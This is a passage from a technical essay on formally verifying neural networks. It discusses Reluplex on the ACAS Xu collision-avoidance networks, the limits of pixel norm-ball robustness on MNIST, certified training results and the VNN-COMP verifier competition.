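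- If x₂ is at most 0.6, h₁ is on and the margin is 0.8 − x₂, which is at least 0.2.
- If x₂ is at least 0.6, h₁ is off and the margin is x₂ − 0.4, which is also at least 0.2.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the answer is A for every value of x₂. A verifier that bounded the two neurons separately could guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.4, which is not enough to prove that the answer is always A.

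With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex therefore splits as late as possible. It first ignores the link between each neuron's sum and its activation, solves the linear problem that remains, and then repairs the neurons whose sum and activation do not match. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps computing bounds on the sums, because a neuron whose sum cannot change sign in the region needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, it was often enough to split about 10% of the neurons.

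Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the others solved three.

However, no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues prove this by translating 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause on a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate this clause:

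y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, so a puzzle with n clauses has a solution exactly when the results can sum to n. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The proof also has to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The condition Katz and colleagues print for this holds for every x from 0 to 1, so it excludes none of them. An easy fix is to require ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½, which happens only at 0 and 1.

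Reluplex is sound and complete as a mathematical procedure. The program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, which introduces rounding errors. It monitors these errors and corrects them when they grow, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Five points and five radii

Katz and colleagues tested two kinds of claim, one of which was local robustness. They took one of the 45 networks and five arbitrary inputs, and checked whether the advisory stays the same throughout an L∞ ball of radius 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1 around each input.

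| Point | Largest radius proved safe | Smallest tested radius with an adversarial example | Time for all five radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 0.1 | none found | 2 hours |
| 3 | 0.1 | none found | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 47 minutes |
| 5 | 0.1 | none found | 5.7 hours |

Proofs become much slower as the ball grows, because fewer neurons keep the same sign throughout it. At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. Finding a violation can be much faster than completing a proof. At point 1, Reluplex found one within a radius of 0.05 in 24 seconds.

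It is hard to tell from these results whether the network is good enough at points 1 and 4. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the acceptable radius depends on the point. The network should tolerate large changes deep inside a region where one advisory is right, but even a tiny radius may be acceptable near the border with another advisory. They leave open how to choose the points and radii.

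Their partial remedy is to limit how far the scores can move, whether or not the advisory changes. They tested whether every score stays within ε of its value at the point for all inputs within a radius of 0.018. Three of five arbitrary points passed for ε = 0.01, four for 0.02 and all five for 0.03. The last proof for point 1 took over ten hours on one machine. This test also works near a border, where the advisory should change but the scores should not jump, though somebody has to choose ε as well as the radius.

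The radii have no units, because the networks work with rescaled inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list the valid ranges: 0 to 60,760 feet for the distance, a full circle for each angle, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. If each range is rescaled to length 1, the radii correspond to these changes in either direction:

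| Radius | Distance | Each angle | Ownship speed | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 608 ft | 3.6° | 11 ft/s | 12 ft/s |
| 0.025 | 1,519 ft | 9° | 27.5 ft/s | 30 ft/s |
| 0.1 | 6,076 ft | 36° | 110 ft/s | 120 ft/s |

A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. Even the smallest ball allows the distance to change by more than this threshold. At a radius of 0.1, an intruder 20° to the left can move to 16° on the right, where the best turn may well be different. A network that gives the same advice throughout such a ball is robust, but its advice could be wrong in part of the ball.

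Because the inputs have physical units, an engineer can improve on a single radius by matching the region to the sensors' accuracy. If the sensors are accurate to 150 feet, 1° and 10 feet per second, the region can be a box with those half-widths, or about 0.0025, 0.003 and 0.009 in rescaled coordinates. Reluplex accepts any linear limits on the inputs, so a box with different sides is no harder to specify than a ball. The sensors' data sheet would justify the size of the box, but not the assumption that the same advisory is right everywhere in it.

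Even in physical units, a region around one encounter can leave out a very similar one. Relative headings of 3.12 and −3.12 radians are both almost head-on and differ by only about 2.5°, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a ball around the first leaves out the second.

### Boxes that experts described in words

The other kind of claim covers much larger regions. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties that they first describe in ordinary language and then write as limits on the inputs and scores. In the first, the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. The limits are:

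- distance: at least 55,947.691 feet
- ownship speed: at least 1,145 feet per second
- intruder speed: at most 60 feet per second
- both angles: anything
- required output: a score of at most 1,500 for "clear of conflict"

The box covers every direction the intruder could come from and extends to the edge of the system's range, at about 10 nautical miles. Reluplex proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours total, and timed out on the other four.

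A pilot can judge whether this box fits its description, but nobody can do that for a ball of 784 pixel values. The precise limits probably did not come from pilots, though. The speed limits cut off exactly the top 5% of one range and the bottom 5% of the other. A distance is given to a thousandth of a foot, which suggests that someone chose a round number in rescaled coordinates and converted it to feet.

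Keeping the score for "clear of conflict" below 1,500 also does not guarantee that the network chooses it, because another advisory can score lower. The second property constrains the advice more directly, requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option for a similarly distant and slow intruder. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks the property applies to. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The proof attempt had exposed a mistake in the specification, and the networks stayed unchanged.

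Reluplex found a mistake in a network when checking the eighth property. Under this property, if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network should advise either continuing that turn or clear of conflict. For one input, the network advised neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

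Some of the properties allow the advisory to vary within a region where requiring a single one would be wrong. The third property covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, nearly straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It requires only that the network does not report clear of conflict, so left and right turns both satisfy it. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks tested.

The fifth property does specify the correct advisory, a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved it in about five and a half hours. But the box covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, and the property concerns the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. Every encounter in the box is therefore already a near mid-air collision by the 500-foot definition, and the advice comes too late to prevent it.

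The regions can also come from labelled inputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports using Reluplex to check ACAS Xu regions derived this way. The network was safe against every wrong advisory in 125 regions, and against particular wrong advisories in 52 more. Deriving regions from data takes less expert effort, but it assumes that the labels of a group of examples also hold for the inputs between them.

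### From one advisory to a whole encounter

ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second, and each turn changes the inputs for the next advisory. A proof about single advisories does not cover a sequence of them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, make the same criticism for self-driving cars, and conclude that pointwise robustness provides no evidence that the system as a whole is robust.

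Some researchers therefore verify the network together with the aircraft's motion. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) does this for simplified systems by calculating a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach and checking it for collisions. Bak and Tran use the ACAS Xu networks themselves and work backwards from the collisions.

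The method first rounds positions, speeds and headings, so that the network has to run only once for each rounded state. It then divides all possible collisions into small sets. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this step, going back one second at a time. If a chain reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, an encounter that began outside the system's range ends in a collision. If every chain runs out of possible states before reaching that distance, the rounded system is safe.

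Bak and Tran favour the system by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows advisories instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, their search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one of them, a fast intruder is catching up with a slow ownship that is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the ownship back into the path. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

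The rounded system also shows that constant advice within a cell does not guarantee safety. It gives the same advisory for all states that round to the same values, so its advice is constant within every cell by construction, but the aircraft still collided.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not extend to the original networks, which allowed a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

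Simulation alone would have missed collisions at high ownship speeds. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same height and found about 17 collisions per batch. The ownship was no faster than 452.3 feet per second in any of these collisions, while the backward search found a collision at 881.6 feet per second.

### Who has to justify the region

Aviation regulators ask for more than safety at selected points. Vidot and colleagues summarise the European rules as requiring that a system safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added guidance for machine learning in a concept paper. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) dates the second issue of that paper to March 2024. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), applicants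 must give evidence that a model is stable and robust across its entire operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including rare and extreme ones.

In a 2026 paper for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for evidence of safe performance within the system's "declared operational domain". The company seeking approval therefore has to declare that domain and defend it, and five arbitrary points would cover very little of it. Reluplex's seventh property did cover the full range of all five inputs. The property was that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, but Reluplex timed out trying to verify it.

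These requirements are still being developed. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act underspecifies both the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it.

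The international standard for formal proofs about neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), distinguishes robustness, the ability to maintain performance under varying conditions, from stability, the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change. Anyone who claims stability must state the domain over which it holds, but the standard doesn't prescribe the domain's size. It recommends testing stability where people already know, from the developer or another source such as simulation, that the expected answer is similar throughout the domain.

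ISO/IEC also has a separate category, reachability, for behavior over many steps, and gives aircraft collision avoidance as an example. To prove a reachability property, the developer must supply a model of the environment and a set of starting states. For ACAS Xu, the developer must therefore justify assumptions about how the intruder flies and how quickly the ownship responds, as well as the limits on distance, angle and speed.

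## Handwritten digits and the limits of pixel norm balls

Researchers usually draw a norm ball around a scanned digit and choose the radius themselves, because they have no sensor accuracy figures to base the region on, as an engineer does for ACAS Xu. They have certified larger balls for MNIST digits than for other common image datasets, and they have also looked most closely at which images the balls contain on MNIST.

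### What a ball allows

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). How much an image in the ball can differ from the original depends heavily on the norm:

| Ball | Change concentrated in a few pixels | Change spread over all pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L0, radius 25 | 25 pixels take any value | impossible, since 759 pixels stay fixed |
| L1, radius 10 | 10 pixels go from black to white | every pixel moves by 0.013 |
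| L2, radius 1.58 | 2 pixels go from black to white | every pixel moves by 0.056 |
| L∞, radius 0.3 | no pixel moves by more than 0.3 | every pixel moves by 0.3 |

The L∞ ball in the last row includes images in which all 784 pixels change by 76 of the 255 grey levels, but it excludes an image in which a single background pixel turns white, though nobody would read the digit differently.

Verifiers tend to use L∞ balls because they are boxes. Each pixel has a lowest and a highest value that do not depend on the other pixels, so two linear limits per pixel describe the whole region. An L2 ball has a curved surface, and the L0 ball in the table is a union of about 10⁴⁷ boxes, one for each choice of 25 pixels. The file format of VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, also suits boxes. A tool receives a robustness claim as a box of inputs and the condition that some wrong class wins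 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The claim holds if no input in the box meets the condition.

The balls' locations also have to be chosen. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write that designers would like to know about every relevant ball, but nobody has formally characterized which balls are relevant. In practice, researchers use balls around the images in a test set.

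### How the radii became standard

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, trace the use of norm balls on MNIST to a 2015 paper that proposed them as a toy task for comparing models. A few years later, researchers were arguing that a digit classifier is robust to adversarial examples if it gives the same answer throughout the ball around each training image.

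The usual L∞ radii are now 0.1, 0.3 or occasionally 0.4 for MNIST, 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Later papers keep these radii so that readers can compare results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, for example, follows the protocol of a 2024 paper. A radius of 0.3 is almost ten times as large as 8/255, and this gap probably reflects how much change networks can withstand more than how much people can tolerate. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues wrote in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that MNIST was the only image collection on which anyone had trained networks to resist large changes.

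Some benchmarks for verifiers are built around difficulty, as their proposers' descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* show (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). For one benchmark, which uses CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 1/255, the proposers removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example and those that a simple verifier could already handle. For a power grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the perturbation size by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a violation. Selecting problems by difficulty is a sensible way to compare verifiers, but it provides no evidence about whether the right answer stays the same throughout the region.

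### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to prove something about a box that takes the least computation. It works through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. The centre of the box passes through a linear layer like an ordinary input. The half-width of each new interval is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. ReLU then acts on each end of the interval separately.

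For the two-pixel network at (0.6, 0.4), this method gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 6ε on the margin, which proves safety only for ε below about 0.067, although the true radius is 0.1. At ε = 0.08, the intervals allow a margin of −0.08, while the lowest margin any input produces is 0.08. The neuron h₁ is lowest when the second pixel brightens to 0.48, and h₂ is lowest when the same pixel darkens to 0.32. No single image does both, but the intervals do not record how the neurons depend on each other.

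The looseness grows from layer to layer, so intervals usually prove very little about a large network with ordinary training. Certified training addresses this by computing, at each step, the worst margin that the intervals allow and adjusting the weights to improve it. The trained network's intervals are then tight enough to be useful. Perhaps surprisingly, the training methods that currently give the best results rely on these loose interval bounds, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* notes.

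Huan Zhang and colleagues published a variant in 2019 that uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. One of their MNIST networks reached a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the original image's correct label to every point in the ball.

### Digits that change class inside the ball

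Tramèr and colleagues searched pixel norm balls around handwritten digits for images that people would put in a different class from the original. They call an image an invariance-based adversarial example if people see a different digit but the classifier's answer stays the same. In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes although people still see the same digit. An image that people cannot read as any digit counts as neither.

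Their automated method starts from a test image, such as an 8. It makes many altered copies of the training images of other digits, rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels, shearing them by up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. It then finds the copy nearest to the 8, which might be a 3 in almost the same position.

For the L0 norm, the method marks every pixel where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range and groups these pixels into clusters. Some clusters help turn the 8 into a 3, while others only make a stroke longer or thicker. The method tries every combination of clusters, and a generative network scores how plausible each resulting digit is. This search halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from the originals by an average of 25.9 pixels, and in one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into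 a 5.

For the L∞ norm, the method moves each pixel's value by at most ε towards its value in the target image. Tramèr and colleagues chose target digits that had produced convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original digit was a 1.

One of them also changed 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unmodified. A modified image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

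| Images | Automated method | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | |
| L0 | 55% | |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Careless labelling is unlikely to explain the results, since all evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

Much of the jump from 26% to 88% probably comes from how bright a new stroke can be relative to an old one. At ε = 0.3, an editor can brighten the black background to 0.3 and fade a white stroke to 0.7, so a new stroke is less than half as bright as an old one. At ε = 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the new stroke is two-thirds as bright.

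At ε = 0.5, every pixel can be changed to 0.5, whether it starts black, white or in between. The ball around every digit therefore contains the same uniformly grey image. A classifier assigns that image only one class, so no classifier can be robust with ε = 0.5 at two digits of different classes. A certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 is impressive as engineering, but that radius is already close to the one at which the task becomes impossible.

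### Proofs of wrong answers

Tramèr and colleagues ran Zhang's certified network on all 100 of the automated images for ε = 0.4, including those that had not changed class. The network gave the original test label for 96% of them but agreed with the people on only 63% (the figure in the paper's results section; its introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with the people on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among the ten digits.

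The certificates are valid. But if the ball around a 3 contains an image that people read as an 8, a proof that the network labels everything in the ball a 3 also proves that it misclassifies that image.

If the 50 digits are typical, about 88% of the test images have a picture of another digit within 0.4. The network has certificates for 87% of the test images, so at least 75% have both a certificate and a picture of another digit within that distance. For these images, the certificate also proves that the network makes a mistake inside the ball.

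Networks without certificates showed a similar problem. Tramèr and colleagues compared five robust networks with an undefended one on the images that had changed class. At ε = 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images, while a network trained against attacks of that size agreed on none. At ε = 0.4, the undefended network agreed on 51% and a network called Binary-ABS on 8%, though Binary-ABS had a reported accuracy of 60% under attacks of that size. The samples are small, because the automated L∞ method changed the class of only a minority of its 100 images, but every robust network did worse than the undefended one.

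They also trained a series of networks against attacks with radii from 0 to 0.4. On the modified digits, networks with larger training radii agreed with people less often, and even training at radii below 0.1 made a network worse than an undefended one. Resistance to ordinary adversarial examples mostly stopped at the training radius. A network trained at 0.3 was right on 92% of images under attacks of that size but only 7% at 0.4. The tendency to overlook real changes extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on digits modified by 0.3 or more.

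### Why the test set looked fine

These networks classified 99% of unmodified digits correctly even though they ignored real changes to a digit. Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Their classifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 and then passes the result to a neural network. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so changes of less than 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image and the classifier is very robust. But rounding also erases a new stroke with a brightness of 0.45, so two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical.

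The rounding barely lowers accuracy on the test set, because MNIST contains few faint strokes. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their modified images.

Such a dataset can also make a poor clue look reliable. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is presumably of little use for recognizing an 8 in general, but in MNIST it is a fairly good predictor, and L∞ changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect the count.

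Tramèr and colleagues express this idea in a small mathematical model. Each input contains two numbers, x₁, which is +½ or −½, and x₂, which is +1 or −1. The sign of x₁ is the true class. The sign of x₂ matches it only slightly more often than chance in the world at large, but almost always in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has almost perfect test accuracy, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of just over ½ to x₁ reverses the true class. At a radius of 0.99, the classifier's robust accuracy is almost perfect when measured against the dataset's labels, yet an adversary can make its answer wrong every time.

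Training on examples that vary the useless clues should help if those clues are known in advance. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the training digits before adding the L∞ changes. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on modified digits, but those trained with large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### Why a better distance is hard to find

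The trouble with the L∞ ball might seem to lie in the L∞ norm, which is a crude measure of how similar two pictures look. Tramèr and colleagues define what an ideal replacement would do. A distance is aligned with the oracle if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever x and x₁ have the same true class and x₂ has a different one. With an aligned distance, every picture of a 7 is closer to every other 7 than to any picture of a 1.

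Their Lemma 4 states that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof covers both directions.

Given an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier with one labelled example of each class never makes a mistake. For the ten digits, this means ten pictures. The classifier measures the distance from a new picture x to all ten and assigns x the class of the nearest. If x is a 7, the example of a 7 has the same true class as x and the other nine do not. By the definition of alignment, the 7 is strictly nearer than the rest, so the classifier labels x correctly.

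Now suppose we have a perfect classifier f instead. We can define the distance between two inputs as 0 if f gives them the same class and 1 if it does not. The distance between two 7s is then 0, and the distance between a 7 and a 1 is 1, so the distance is aligned.

Anyone who has one of the two can therefore build the other with little extra work. Geng and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with writing down the right answers by hand, and measuring similarity instead doesn't avoid it.

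L2 distance is not aligned for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a picture with a pineapple, which moved the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. An L2 ball large enough to include the noisy goldfinch therefore also includes the pineapple. With a smaller radius, a network could misclassify the noisy goldfinch without violating the specification.

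### What small balls can establish

Norm balls may still be useful despite Lemma 4, because verification requires much less than alignment. An aligned distance has to rank all pictures correctly, including a slanted 7 in the corner of the image, while a verifier only needs a ball that ends before the nearest picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues write the distance to that picture as ε\*(x), and for a clearly written digit it is presumably well above zero. Any ball with a radius smaller than ε\*(x) contains no picture of another digit, whether or not the norm is aligned.

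If the ball is label-preserving, a classifier that is correct on every image in it must give them all the same label. Robustness in a small ball is therefore necessary for correctness. A network that changes its answer when some pixels change by one grey level has a defect, and identifying it doesn't require a theory of human vision. Robustness in the ball is not sufficient for correctness, because the network can still misclassify a digit just outside it.

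Tramèr and colleagues suggest that aiming for robustness to norm-bounded changes may be "inherently futile" for making models robust to arbitrary adversarial examples, partly because training with even conservative radii made their networks insensitive to real changes in the digits. This is a good argument against treating small-ball robustness as the only goal of training, but a weaker one against certificates. A proof for ε = 0.05 remains true, and may be useful, however the network classifies digits modified by 0.3.

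The practical difficulty is to find out how small is small enough. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues collect several results that give upper limits:

- On CIFAR-10, L∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers.
- Changes of 32/255 are enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another.
- On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is one of the classes.

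The customary 8/255 is well below all of these radii, which is reassuring, but failing to find class changes at a smaller radius would not prove that none exist.

### Distances between images in a dataset

Some researchers have tried to justify the radii by measuring how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distances were:

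| Dataset | From a test image to a training image | Between training images | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

For SVHN, they first removed three of the 73,257 training images, because two were duplicates with different labels and one was very noisy. They made similar exceptions for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

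In every row, the classes are more than twice the typical radius apart, so balls around images of different classes do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier then exists. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. Moving an image x of a cat by less than r produces an image that is less than r from x. The new image is more than r from every dog, because otherwise x would be less than 2r from a dog. The classifier therefore still labels it "cat".

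For these datasets and radii, this result is a good argument against the view many researchers had held that robustness inevitably reduces accuracy. Yang and colleagues add that they measured only the available images and not the whole distribution, which may contain dogs that look like cats.

The theorem concerns the labels at the centres of the balls, so it does not show that "cat" is the right answer everywhere in a ball. Every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from every training image of another class, but Tramèr's handmade changes turned 88% of the test digits they were applied to into other digits within a distance of 0.4. These modified digits were not in the dataset, and the distance between two classes in a dataset is only an upper limit on the distance between their nearest possible pictures.

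Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart. A ball of the usual radius, 0.3, around a test image therefore contains no other test image, so the test set's labels cannot be used to check the assumption that everything in the ball has the same class.

The measurements do show that some radii are too large. Two MNIST training images of different classes are only 0.737 apart, which is less than twice 0.4. No classifier can therefore be robust at both images with ε = 0.4, by the limit Leino and colleagues proved.

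The separation between classes also does not reliably predict how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that networks tend to be more robust when the classes are further apart, but that variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes had different robust accuracies. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that an image is far from every other class but even further from the other images in its own. A nearest-neighbour classifier would misclassify such an image even though the classes are far apart.

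### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified training has improved considerably for small radii and very little for large ones. These are the highest certified accuracies that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* lists for its main network design, from its own experiments and earlier papers:

| Dataset | L∞ radius | Accuracy on unmodified images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.52% | 94.00% |
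| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the previous best was 27.73%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 2021 method based on plain intervals had already reached 34.97%, so five years of work have added about half a percentage point. The MNIST results have also stopped improving, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* suggests that the methods have probably hit a barrier.

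These figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose the training settings that do best on the test set. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* chose the settings on a separate set of CIFAR-10 images, the trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy were almost always worse.

Networks with high certified accuracy have much lower ordinary accuracy. Bastani's CIFAR-10 network from 2016, which had no certificates, classified 91.31% of unmodified test images correctly, while a network with the best certified accuracy at 8/255 classifies little more than half of them correctly.

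At ε = 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues turned 26% of the MNIST digits they edited by hand into a different digit. If those digits are typical, 94% certified accuracy means that at least 20% of the test images have both a certificate and a picture of another digit inside the ball. Raising certified accuracy at this radius to 100% would guarantee more mistakes on such pictures, so it may not be a useful goal.

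### The competition between verifiers

VNN-COMP measures how well tools prove or refute claims about given networks and regions. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools for 30 benchmarks with 3,618 claims in total, up from seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks in 2025.

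α,β-CROWN won in both years and has come first every year since 2021. It replaces intervals with bounds that are linear functions of the inputs, so it keeps some information about how neurons depend on each other. In the two-pixel example, linear bounds give the exact lowest margin for every ε below 0.1. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, much as Reluplex does, and processes many cases in parallel on a GPU.

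A team at Stony Brook University took second place in 2026 with vibecheck, a verifier it created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed over many years. Writing a competitive verifier therefore takes far less human work than before, though this has not made it easier to choose a region that contains the right images.

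The benchmarks now include VGG16, the 138-million-parameter network on which DLV tested a limited selection of changes in 2017. The 18 claims about VGG16 cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Since 2026, the competition has also had a more expressive file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can describe non-linear conditions and claims about several networks at once.

Even when the box is stated precisely, rounding errors can make a verdict ambiguous. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that were counterexamples on one machine but not on another. They published two rankings, one of which allowed a small tolerance, and the two differed only in fifth and sixth place.

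Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the inputs slightly enlarges the region, so one tool can correctly prove the claim for the original region while another finds a counterexample just outside it. In 2026, the organisers therefore required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the region. They still accepted deviations of up to 0.0001 in the network's outputs, but did not let a counterexample that needed this allowance count against another tool's proof.

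### Same accuracy, different certificates

Two networks with the same design and accuracy can also have very different certified shares. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* demonstrates this with ten small networks trained on MNIST with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Test accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points.

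The paper then used α,β-CROWN to check the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image:

| L∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

A radius of 0.007 is less than two grey levels, so a change of this size is very unlikely to turn one digit into another. The gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 points.

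Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 96.6%, so the difference does not come from a lucky choice of test images. On a second dataset, in which networks had to recognise frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points, but the correlation between the two halves fell as low as 31.1%. Picking the network with the most certificates on one set of Mars images would therefore not guarantee a good result on the next.

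*On the Extreme Variance* also surveys 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the 28.9 points for MNIST, and the paper concludes that such results are likely unconvincing.

This conclusion goes too far. The ten MNIST networks were trained in the ordinary way, and the paper examined radii at which the certified share was falling steeply, so small differences between networks had a large effect. The count also depends on the time limit, because an image that the verifier cannot settle within five minutes receives no certificate even if the network is robust there. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* repeated certified training with three seeds per configuration and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. The warning applies mainly to people who train a network in the ordinary way and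 verify it afterwards. They need to verify the exact network they intend to use, and verify it again whenever they retrain it.

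## Rotated and shifted images

Rotating a handwritten 7 by ten degrees switches many pixels between black and white, but people still read it as a 7. A small L∞ ball around the original image excludes the rotated digit, and a ball large enough to include it also contains nearly every other image. We therefore learn very little from a certificate for a pixel norm ball about how a classifier handles a slightly rotated digit.

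For changes like this, researchers can define the region with a formula. A manipulation T takes a picture x and a parameter c, such as an angle, and produces the changed picture T(x, c). If C is the permitted range of c, the region is

η(x) = { T(x, c) : c in C }.

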